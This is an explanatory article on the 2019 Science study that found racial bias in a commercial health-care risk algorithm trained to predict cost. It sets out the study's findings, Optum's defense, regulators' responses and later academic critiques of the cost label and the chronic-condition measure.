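# The debate over Ziad Obermeyer's 2019 study of racial bias in a health-care algorithm

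## What the 2019 study did and found

In October 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* in the journal *Science*. They studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The four researchers, who worked at Berkeley, the University of Chicago and two Boston hospitals, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They traced the gap to a single design decision by the manufacturer, which had built the algorithm to predict what patients would cost. Hospitals used that prediction as a guide to how much care patients needed.

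### The program and the score

A care management program gives patients with complex needs extra nurses, appointments and coordination. Hong, Siegel and Ferris (2014), in *Caring for High-Need, High-Cost Patients*, compared 18 such programs and found that most were built around a care manager, typically a nurse. The care manager assesses each patient, keeps doctors and social services informed of one another's work, and steps in when the patient's condition changes, ideally before the patient needs an emergency visit. Most contact is by telephone, every week to every month, and a single manager or team may have 25 to 500 patients. Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, describes a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers who arrange visiting nurses and transport to appointments, sort out prescription refills and help with paperwork.

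All this is expensive, so places are limited and a hospital has to choose which patients to enroll. Ideally it would choose those who will benefit most, but it is hard to know how each patient would fare with and without the program. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to forecast need.

The algorithm expresses its forecast as a risk score for each patient. The hospital in the study used two cutoffs. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the care management program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor some background on them and asked whether the program would help. The final decision on enrollment depended on the doctor's judgment as well as the score.

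The algorithm produces a score from a year of a patient's insurance claims data, which include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Race is not an input. The algorithm's label, meaning the outcome it learns to predict, is the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

Cost was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people running care management programs really want to predict. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide for hospitals and regulators, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) distinguish an algorithm's "ideal target" from its "actual target". The ideal target in this case is a patient's future health needs, but insurance files record only costs, not those needs.

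The choice was understandable, since sick people generate medical bills and care management programs exist partly to save money. In a given year, 5% of the population accounts for half of all medical spending, according to *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016), a study of patient selection in a Massachusetts hospital network. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost.

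### The patients

Outside researchers rarely have direct access to a commercial algorithm, so they may document a disparity without being able to identify its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later medical records, so they could explain the disparity as well as measure it.

The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The researchers included all primary care patients in the hospital's risk-based contracts, under which a provider takes on some of the financial risk of its patients' care. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with no other race or ethnicity. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the researchers counted patient-years, each representing one patient observed for one calendar year. The sample had 11,929 patient-years for Black patients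 and 88,080 for White patients. Everyone had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and 28.8% through Medicare, the federal program that mainly serves people over 65. Lack of coverage therefore cannot explain any racial gaps in the sample.

The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions, meaning long-term illnesses on a patient's record for the year, such as hypertension, diabetes or heart failure. Black patients averaged 1.90 conditions and White patients 1.20, although Black patients were almost three years younger on average.

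### One formula, two answers

There are many ways to define a biased score, and an algorithm cannot in general satisfy all of them together. Obermeyer and colleagues picked a definition close to the way the hospital used the score, which is calibration across groups. Patients with the same score should have the same average outcome whatever their group:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

R is the risk score, Y is the outcome being examined, and E is the average. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, call this condition "sufficiency" and reserve "calibration" for a stricter one, in which each group's average outcome must also equal the score. The weaker condition is enough here because the hospital used the scores to rank patients, and a ranking only requires that a given position mean the same thing for everyone.

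The formula leaves Y open, and the whole controversy grows out of that. Obermeyer and colleagues filled it in twice.

The researchers first used each patient's actual costs in the following year as the outcome, Y. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995, a difference of about 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4%. The algorithm did well on this test because a given score corresponded to roughly the same future spending in both groups. An audit that checked only costs would have found little to report.

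The researchers then compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure readings and laboratory results than White patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same offer of help. When the researchers simulated a ranking without this gap, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer later confirmed the underlying disparity in its own national data.

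### Why the two answers differ

Both results can hold only if illness and spending are related differently in the two groups. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this and found that, among patients with the same number of active chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than White patients. For scale, the average White patient in the sample cost $7,540.

A count of conditions weights all illnesses equally, but some cost far more to treat than others. If Black patients tended to have the cheaper ones, a spending gap would appear even with no difference in how patients were treated. So the researchers also held constant the specific illnesses in the count, and the gap shrank to $1,144. More than a third of the original gap therefore reflects which conditions patients had.

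Black patients had an average cost of $8,442, about 12% above the White average, and a slightly higher average risk score. But they had 58% more active chronic conditions. Spending rose with illness in both groups, but it rose less for Black patients than for White patients.

The mix of spending also differed. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They seem to have received less planned care and more care after something had gone wrong, though the spending data alone cannot prove it.

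Obermeyer and colleagues relied on earlier research for the possible causes and did not try to separate them in their own data. Poverty keeps even insured people from care, through distance, lack of transport, or a job or small children that make a weekday appointment difficult. Race may also matter more directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of the health system. The best evidence they cite for a direct effect is an experiment in Oakland by Marcella Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani, who randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Patients took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the provider was Black.

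Suppose a Black patient and a White patient have the same four conditions but, for whatever reasons, the Black patient will receive less care for them next year. An accurate forecast of cost must rank the Black patient lower. To get the same score, the Black patient would need a fifth condition or more severe forms of the same four. Obermeyer and his colleagues wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." Making the algorithm better at predicting costs would therefore not close the gap.

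Leaving race out of the inputs does not help either. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* points out that the algorithm accurately predicted the cost differences between Black and White patients without a race variable. The algorithm's inputs include the previous year's procedures and spending, and a patient who got less care last year will often get less care next year.

The authors call this label choice bias, which arises because the label differs from the ideal target by more for one group than for another. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that it is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. An ordinary check can miss this bias because it only compares an algorithm's predictions with the label the algorithm was built to predict. This algorithm passed that check in the first test.

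### Changing the label

If the label is the source of the problem, then a different label should produce a different group of patients, with everything else left as it was. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this by building three algorithms of their own on the hospital's data. All three used the same training method, and all three excluded race. The only thing that varied was the label:

- total cost over the year, as in the commercial algorithm;
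- avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospitalizations;
- the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

Avoidable cost was a candidate because, on the evidence, care management programs reduce only some kinds of spending. They work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money might therefore do better to look for the costs a program can prevent.

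The researchers trained each algorithm on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third, the holdout, so that they would not judge it on cases it could have memorized. They then took the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score and calculated the group's share of the holdout's costs and illnesses, as well as the share of the group that was Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
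|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last column changes the most. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The 14.1% comes from the researchers' own cost algorithm, while the 17.7% in the simulation comes from the commercial one, which its manufacturer trained on national data. Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample, so they were somewhat overrepresented in the top group even when the algorithm predicted cost.

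Each algorithm did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three as notably similar in performance, which is fair for avoidable costs but a little generous for total costs. When the label changes from total cost to chronic conditions, the top group's share of all spending falls from 16.5% to 12.1%, a loss of more than a quarter, while its share of chronic conditions rises from 10.5% to 14.8%. The choice of label would therefore make a noticeable difference to a hospital trying to find either its most expensive patients or its sickest ones.

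The middle row is perhaps the most telling, because it shows that the Black share of the top group can rise considerably even when the algorithm still predicts costs rather than illnesses. Training on avoidable cost instead of total cost raised that share by about half, to 21.0%. The top group also accounted for more of the avoidable spending than under either of the other labels, and for only 2.3 percentage points less of total spending than under the total-cost label.

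The formal test behind the last column compares the proportions of Black patients that two labels put above the cutoff, and these clearly differ. But the experiment cannot show which label is biased unless someone says what the program is for. Obermeyer and colleagues say it is for patients with complex health needs, and they use active chronic conditions as their main measure of those needs.

Critics have questioned each part of the study. Some argue that a score can't be biased if it predicts cost accurately for both groups, which is all its manufacturer built it to do. Others doubt that a count of chronic conditions measures the need for care. People also disagree about whether the finding holds under other measures of fairness and in other patients' records.

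## Whether an accurate cost predictor can be biased

The paper in *Science* did not name the algorithm or its maker. Within days the press had identified the software as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a health-services company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Obermeyer and colleagues had contacted the company after completing their analysis, and it had repeated the work on its own records of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, with the same result. Optum did not dispute the numbers but disagreed about what they meant, calling the study's conclusions "misleading".

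### Optum's defense

In a statement that Morse quoted in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost". In the version in GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, UnitedHealth added that this "is what it was designed to do". Optum also said that the cost model was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise and knowledge of the patient. It called the hospital's use of the model misleading, which moved part of the blame onto its customer.

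New York's regulators took a harder line. On October 25, 2019, Linda Lacewell, head of the state's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm "is not racially discriminatory" or stop using it. As quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not" and warned that a Black patient's past costs may not reflect that patient's medical needs. On this view, Optum could not defend the model on the grounds that it was designed to predict cost.

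Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* that the letter was the first step in an investigation. That December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five large health insurers, including UnitedHealth, to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias* that the New York investigation was still open then. The regulators do not appear to have announced a result since.

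### The argument from purpose

The case against the score has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The hospital used the score to find the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. Among equally sick patients, Black patients cost less.
3. So a score that ranks patients accurately by cost will rank Black patients below equally sick White patients, and understate their need.

Optum's claim that the algorithm predicts costs accurately contradicts neither premise. The argument relies on that accuracy, because an accurate forecast reproduces the difference in spending, which an inaccurate one might have obscured.

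Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have the same number of active chronic conditions, the White patient will cost $10,000 next year, and the hospital offers help to everyone with a forecast above $9,000. In the study, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of conditions, which would put this Black patient's cost at $8,199. With a perfectly accurate forecast, only the White patient would be offered help. If the two have exactly the same illnesses, the relevant gap is $1,144, and the Black patient's forecast of $8,856 is still below the cutoff.

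Suppose a second White patient will also cost $8,199, the same as the Black patient. Both have the same score, so an audit of costs would find nothing wrong. But on average, White patients with those bills are healthier than Black patients with them. The example shows only the direction of the error, because the $1,801 is an average over the whole sample and patients near the hospital's real cutoff cost far more than these three.

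Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is a matter of evidence and depends partly on whether a count of conditions is a fair measure of sickness. The first concerns the algorithm's purpose, which the two sides dispute. Obermeyer and colleagues write that its "stated goal is to predict complex health needs", whereas UnitedHealth says the model was built to predict cost. Optum's statement weakens that defense, because it describes the cost model as one of the elements "intended to be used to select patients" for care programs. If Optum intended hospitals to use the forecast to select patients, it can hardly blame them for doing so.

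### The tool, its use or its marketing

Obermeyer and colleagues concede that, judged on cost alone, "one could call the algorithm unbiased." They also call the choice of cost reasonable, since the program exists partly to reduce spending and the most expensive patients could plausibly benefit most. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer says that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's health care needs and that many data sets already contain it in usable form.

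The remaining dispute is largely about responsibility. "The big question is, is it the tool or how the tool was used?" asked Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, in Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019). She pointed out that the study covered one academic medical center, and that good practice often combines several kinds of information. Other hospitals may well have relied on the score less. But at this one, the score alone determined which patients the hospital identified automatically, and a score below the 55th percentile did not trigger a referral to the patient's doctor. UnitedHealth says Impact Pro also has more than 600 clinical measures for spotting gaps in care, but they could not affect a cutoff that the hospital applied to the cost score.

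Whether the score is biased depends on what someone uses it for. An insurer could use the same forecast to set aside money for next year's claims, and the difference in health between Black and White patients with equal scores would not make its budget wrong. The problem arises when a hospital treats expected cost as a measure of need, which marketing can encourage. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues imagine an auditor who asks a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts and is told that it predicts risk. The auditor has to read the developer's promotional materials carefully to learn that "risk" means next year's costs. Optum's share of the blame therefore depends partly on what it told hospitals the score meant.

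At the researchers' suggestion, Optum, the algorithm's maker, kept its data and methods but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. Under the original label, Black patients in the company's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. "This is not a problem with one algorithm, or one company," Obermeyer said in Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), and he blamed the health system's general approach.

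### A program that only wants to save money

If a hospital runs its care management program only to save money, it has no reason to care that Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score, and total cost looks like the obvious label for the algorithm to predict.

But a program saves only the costs it can prevent. Suppose one hypothetical patient will need $60,000 of planned cancer treatment and another will need $20,000 of emergency admissions for poorly controlled heart failure. A nurse who phones every week can do little to reduce the first patient's costs but might prevent much of the second's, yet a ranking by total cost puts the cancer patient first. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore suggest training the algorithm to predict avoidable costs, which also raised the Black share of the top group in their experiments.

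The reply is good but doesn't settle the matter. Some emergency visits and hospital stays would happen no matter how attentive the nurse was, so "avoidable" cost is only a proxy for what the hospital wants to know, which is how much enrollment would change each patient's costs. None of the labels measures that. If a program cut every patient's costs by the same percentage, ranking by total cost would save the most money. Total cost would then be the right label for that goal, and anyone who objected to the racial gap would have to object to the goal. The evidence on care management programs suggests that they don't cut every patient's costs by the same percentage.

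### What the doctors' decisions changed

The claim that the doctor decides can be checked against the hospital's enrollment records. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the patients in the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with the groups produced by four simulated ways of filling the places.

| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
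|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

For the random version, the researchers kept the real enrollment rate at each percentile of the score and drew names without regard to race or health. The resulting group was 18.3% Black, less than one percentage point below the actual figure, and chance could easily account for the difference (P = 0.83). The researchers credit doctors with correcting "a small part of the algorithm's bias", but given these numbers, even that may overstate the doctors' effect.

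Doctors could have enrolled more Black patients using the same scores. When the researchers kept the enrollment rate at each score percentile but chose the patients with the most predicted conditions, the Black share rose to 26.9%, most of the way to the 29.2% they got by ignoring the commercial score. The hospital's actual enrollees had about the same share of all chronic conditions as the random group, so there is no sign in this measure that doctors used their knowledge to pick out the sickest patients.

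The doctors may not be entirely to blame for that. Enrollment also depended on administrative factors that the simulations leave out, such as which clinic patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. Doctors may also have noticed needs that a count of conditions doesn't reflect.

The simulations also don't show whom doctors would have chosen without seeing a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always compare an algorithm's decisions with those people make without it before concluding that the algorithm makes things worse. In his team's unpublished work on public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than people. That finding favors algorithms, but it hardly helps Optum, whose defense relies on doctors to make up for the score's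 limits.

### What "biased" means here

Mullainathan and Obermeyer returned to the question in a 2021 paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. A is cost and B is need. The title amounts to a short reply to Optum, which had defended only the prediction of cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues reply more fully in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. They propose that if an algorithm gives two people the same score, they "should have the same basic needs", and they describe two ways an algorithm can fail this test. Some algorithms predict the right target but do so poorly for certain groups. Pulse oximeters, for instance, estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, and they perform poorly in Black patients, probably because developers calibrated them mainly on White patients. An ordinary accuracy check can catch that problem. Other algorithms predict the wrong target.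 Obermeyer and colleagues place the cost algorithm in this second group, writing that it "predicted a biased target very well."

They compare such an algorithm to the genie in a joke who hears "I want to be rich" and starts calling the wisher Rich. The comparison supports part of Optum's position, since the genie did exactly as it was told. It also implies that the fault lies with the people who chose cost as the label and those who used the result as a measure of need, because they correspond to the wisher.

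The *Playbook* also has a legal parallel in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that used minimum heights and weights as a proxy for job applicants' strength. The minimums disadvantaged women, and measuring applicants more precisely would have made no difference. An article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, recommends a similar approach for regulators, who would ask whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. They could answer from the algorithm's scores, without access to its inner workings. But someone would first have to state the ideal target, and Optum and the researchers disagree about what it is.

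The argument becomes somewhat less heated if "bias" is a technical term. The economist Charles Manski, in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (revised in 2022), takes the *Playbook* to mean statistical bias in estimation, as opposed to psychological bias in doctors' decisions. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is systematically too high or too low for the quantity it is meant to measure. The same number can then be nearly unbiased as an estimate of cost but biased as an estimate of need, and saying so does not require accusing the software or its developers of prejudice.

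Manski's reading explains the *Playbook*'s two kinds of failure well, but it omits how psychological bias can lead to statistical bias. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that doctors recommend less care for Black patients. Less care lowers the costs recorded in the data, which can make the score statistically biased. They also make the moral claim that using cost as a proxy "values people who get health care more than people who need health care."

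Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, go further and argue that the main problem was "not model bias in the conventional sense" but a misalignment between the target (need) and the proxy (cost). This differs mostly in vocabulary from what the *Playbook* calls label choice bias. They also argue that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity, which is doubtful. It would have passed as a measure of how much care people use, but testing it as a measure of need would have required comparing it with patients' health, as the 2019 study did, and cost fails that test.

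More usefully, they want reviewers to question the proxy before anyone trains a model, because a later fairness adjustment cannot fix a wrong target. When data can support only a narrower claim, they would narrow the claim and keep the work. Optum could then continue selling Impact Pro as an accurate forecast of cost, as long as nobody presented it as a measure of need.

### Whether blaming the label is too narrow

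Other critics think the researchers excused too many people. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, argued this in *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*. She praised the study for tracing the disparity to its mechanism, but objected to how the researchers described the cause. Black patients, she wrote, "do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less." She also objected to the researchers' description of Black patients as having reduced trust in the health system, and wrote instead of the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness. She worried that talk of an algorithm's "bias" would draw attention away from the discrimination that produced the data.

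Benjamin illustrates this with Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with a cancer that proved fatal. The hospital admitted her to a segregated ward. Benjamin imagines that it had instead used a modern risk tool based on cost. The tool does not use race, but it underestimates how much attention Lacks needs because hospitals have spent so little on Black patients. The hospital sends her home, and she dies, as she did in reality.

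Benjamin argues that the same tool "might work similarly for all" if institutions valued Black people more. The argument from purpose supports her claim, because its second premise, that equally sick Black patients cost less, is about American medicine and not the software. If the $1,801 gap closed, an accurate cost forecast would no longer rank the Black patient in the earlier example below the White one.

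Either changing the label or closing the gap in care would remove the bias from the score. A company can change the label in its next version, much sooner than any hospital could undo unequal access to care. But a better label directly helps only the patients who gain a place in the program, which enrolled 1.3% of the sample.

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, develop the same criticism with ideas from social philosophy. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it. Her excellent exam does not fully explain her grade, since several students might have written excellent exams. She got the A because hers was the best and the rules allowed only one. Similarly, an explanation limited to the health algorithm's inner workings might show that past spending has a large effect on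 the score, but not why Black patients' spending was low. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that answering that question requires a "socio-structural" explanation, which covers the history of exclusion and unequal access behind the data.

This is a fair criticism of software that explains a model only by ranking its inputs. It applies less to the 2019 study, which looked outside the algorithm and discussed poverty, discrimination and distrust as causes of the spending gap. Smart and Kasirzadeh, like the study, cite better labels as a remedy for the health algorithm itself. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning the algorithm with another variable is easy, but "the hard part is: what is that other variable?"

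## Whether a count of chronic conditions measures health need

Besides cost, Obermeyer and colleagues relied most on the number of active chronic conditions. They used it to measure the racial gap in health at equal risk scores and proposed it as a label to replace cost. A flaw in the count could undermine one of these uses without affecting the other.

Medical researchers often summarize a patient's health with a count of chronic conditions, which they call a comorbidity score. Obermeyer and his colleagues took theirs from the diagnosis codes in the hospital's electronic records.

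### Conditions that nobody recorded

A condition enters the count only if someone has diagnosed and recorded it. Patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so poor access to care could lower the count just as it lowers costs. Black patients in the sample averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94, although Black patients were sicker.

If doctors miss a larger share of Black patients' chronic conditions than of White patients', the study understates the gap in health between them. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, the average Black patient had 4.8 recorded conditions and the average White patient had 3.8, a gap of 1.0. If doctors had missed a tenth of Black patients' conditions and none of White patients', the true averages would be about 5.3 (4.8 ÷ 0.9) and 3.8, a gap of about 1.5.

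The gap would disappear only if doctors missed about a fifth of White patients' conditions and none of Black patients'. An error in this direction is conceivable, because Black patients spent more time in hospital (0.78 days a year against 0.50) and made more emergency visits, which gave doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. But these extra chances would have to more than make up for Black patients' fewer outpatient visits, and an error large enough to close the gap seems unlikely.

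The objection is stronger when the count is used as the label an algorithm is trained to predict. If an algorithm predicted recorded conditions perfectly, Black and White patients with the same score would have the same number of conditions on file. But if a tenth of Black patients' conditions were missing from the records, they would actually have about 11% more. The algorithm would still be a large improvement on the cost-based score, because on the same assumption Black patients at that score's cutoff have about 40% more actual conditions than White patients.

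Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who both co-wrote the 2019 study, had warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure an algorithm's inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify the errors. The warning applies to recorded diagnoses as much as to bills.

A label that doesn't depend on the doctor's judgment would avoid some of this. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* describes how Pierson and colleagues trained an algorithm on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the usual target, the amount of arthritis that a radiologist sees. The model eliminated existing racial disparities in the assessment of the X-rays. The article recommends using patients' own reports or objective outcomes such as death wherever possible. To use pain or daily functioning as a label, a hospital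 would have to survey its patients, because insurance claims don't contain that information.

### Mild and grave illnesses

The count gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Across the sample, Black patients averaged 0.70 more conditions than White patients, and high blood pressure, uncomplicated diabetes and obesity account for 0.40 of that difference. Cancer and irregular heartbeat were slightly more common among White patients. A skeptic could fairly ask whether a patient with high blood pressure, uncomplicated diabetes and obesity needs more help than a patient with cancer and an irregular heartbeat.

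The mix of illnesses accounts for $657 of the $1,801 cost gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found between Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The remaining $1,144 could still reflect a difference in health need if Black patients tended to have milder cases of the same illnesses. A count of conditions would miss that difference, because a diagnosis code for diabetes covers both well-controlled and dangerous cases.

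The researchers also measured severity and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps imply differences in overall mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Black patients also had worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more severe anemia. The researchers ran checks to rule out a large effect of the care management program on these readings, which would have distorted the comparison.

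Blood pressure and laboratory results don't depend on a diagnosis code, so they also help address the concern about unrecorded conditions, although someone still has to order the blood test. They are less decisive on the $1,144 cost gap, because the researchers compared patients with the same score, not necessarily the same diagnoses. Uncomplicated diabetes appeared in 22% of Black patients' records and 8% of White patients', which by itself would raise the average HbA1c among Black patients. The readings are therefore good evidence that Black patients were sicker than White patients with equal scores, but weaker evidence that Black patients with diabetes had worse cases of it than White patients with diabetes.

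### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong guide to who should get a place. A hospital wants to enroll the patients whom the program will help most, and that is a causal question:

benefit = outcome with the program − outcome without the program

Nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without a care program, so health systems, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, assume that the neediest patients benefit most. If average benefit rises steadily with need, ranking patients by need also ranks them by expected benefit.

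The assumption that patients with more chronic conditions benefit more could easily be wrong. A patient with eight advanced illnesses may be too sick for a nurse's weekly phone call to help, while the same call might help a patient whose only serious problem is uncontrolled diabetes avoid a catastrophe. If patients with moderate needs benefit most, ranking by number of chronic conditions will give places to the wrong people.

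This does little to justify the cost label, though. Hospitals that use cost to estimate need make the same assumption about benefit, and they also assume that cost tracks need equally well in Black and White patients, which the study's evidence contradicts. The racial gap would be harmless only if Black patients gained less from the program than equally sick White patients, by enough to offset the roughly one extra condition they have at the cutoff. The study did not measure this, but it seems at least as plausible that Black patients gain more, since care managers arrange transport and appointments, and difficulty with both is among the suspected reasons for Black patients' lower spending.

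A randomized trial could test the assumption that patients with more chronic conditions benefit more from the program. A hospital with more eligible patients than places could draw lots among patients with a wide range of condition counts, then compare later hospital admissions and blood pressure between those who got a place and those who didn't. If the program's effect grew with the number of conditions for Black and White patients alike, the count would be a good label. Comparing patients just above and just below the existing cutoff might be cheaper, but would measure the benefit only for patients near that cutoff. With enough trial data, developers could try to predict how much each patient would benefit instead of using the count.

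### One proxy in place of another

Obermeyer and colleagues write that health has many dimensions and that "there is no single, precise way to measure it." Replacing cost with the count therefore replaces one proxy with another, and somebody has to judge whether the new one is better.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply to this case a method that social scientists have long used to make such judgments. Social scientists call something like health need a construct, meaning a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct, and researchers assess it using several kinds of evidence.

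Cost has poor content validity. A measure with content validity reflects all of what it is meant to measure and nothing else, but a patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on health. Cost also has poor predictive validity, which is a measure's ability to predict related facts that did not go into it, in this case patients' health.

Jacobs and Wallach also find a problem with discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure not capture some other construct. They consider it surprising that only 18% of the patients the algorithm identified were Black, given the scale of racial health disparities in the United States. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Black patients made up an even smaller share of the sample. Only the comparison of Black and white patients' health at equal scores shows that the figure should have been higher.

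By these standards the condition count is better than cost but far from complete. It leaves out severity, pain, disability and anything undiagnosed. It does have some convergent validity, or agreement with other measures of the same construct, because the blood tests and blood pressure readings also show Black patients to be sicker. Jacobs and Wallach caution that such agreement can mislead if the measures share a flaw. Diagnoses and blood tests share one, since both require the patient to see a doctor.

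### Health as an unseen common cause

In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and two colleagues at Utrecht University propose using many imperfect measures together. They argue that removing racial bias from one proxy does not guarantee its absence from the others. They tested their approach on the released synthetic data, which imitate the hospital's records, so their exact figures deserve some caution.

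They could not reproduce the commercial risk score exactly, so they built a replica from the previous-year variables that best predicted it. The replica ranked patients in a similar order to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

They first tried a standard fairness correction. They included race when they fitted the model for cost, then generated every prediction as if the patient were Black, so that patients whose records differed only by race would get the same score. The racial gap in chronic conditions at a given score shrank only slightly. The correction removes the direct effect of race on the prediction, but the model still predicts cost from records that reflect unequal care.

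They then replaced cost with a latent variable, a quantity that no one observes but that a model infers from its effects. In simplified form, the model has two parts:

H = a·X + b·S + error

Yⱼ = cⱼ·H + errorⱼ

H is the patient's true health, X is the previous year's record and S is race. Each Yⱼ is one of eight measures: the number of active chronic conditions, blood pressure, HbA1c, anemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total cost and avoidable cost. The model treats what the eight measures have in common as health and the rest of each measure as error. A patient's new score is the predicted value of H, again with race set to the same value for everyone. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues estimated the model on half of the data and made predictions for the other half, according to the journal version of their paper, *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021).

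The model assumes straight-line relationships and normally distributed errors. It also assumes conditional independence:

p(Y₁, Y₂ | H) = p(Y₁ | H) · p(Y₂ | H)

The model assumes that among patients with the same true health, one measure carries no information about another, which is hard to believe here. Avoidable cost is part of total cost, and a patient with high blood pressure will often have hypertension in the condition count too. More seriously, poor access to care can lower both a patient's bills and the number of recorded diagnoses. The model would then count part of that shared effect as better health, which is the error it is meant to remove.

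Even so, Boeschoten and colleagues report that the new score did much better on the original test, largely eliminating the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with equal scores. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight measures that define the latent variable. They also say their analysis shows that replacing one proxy with another does not lead to parity. That claim goes beyond what they tested, because they corrected a prediction of cost for race but did not train a model on the condition count alone and compare it with theirs.

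Finally, they let a measure differ by race among equally healthy patients. When they did this for cost, the model fitted the data significantly better. They estimated that White patients' costs were 21.9% higher than those of equally healthy Black patients (95% confidence interval 18.7% to 25.2%). This supports the original study's explanation without relying on the condition count alone. The estimated difference in avoidable cost was only about 5%, with Black patients' costs higher.

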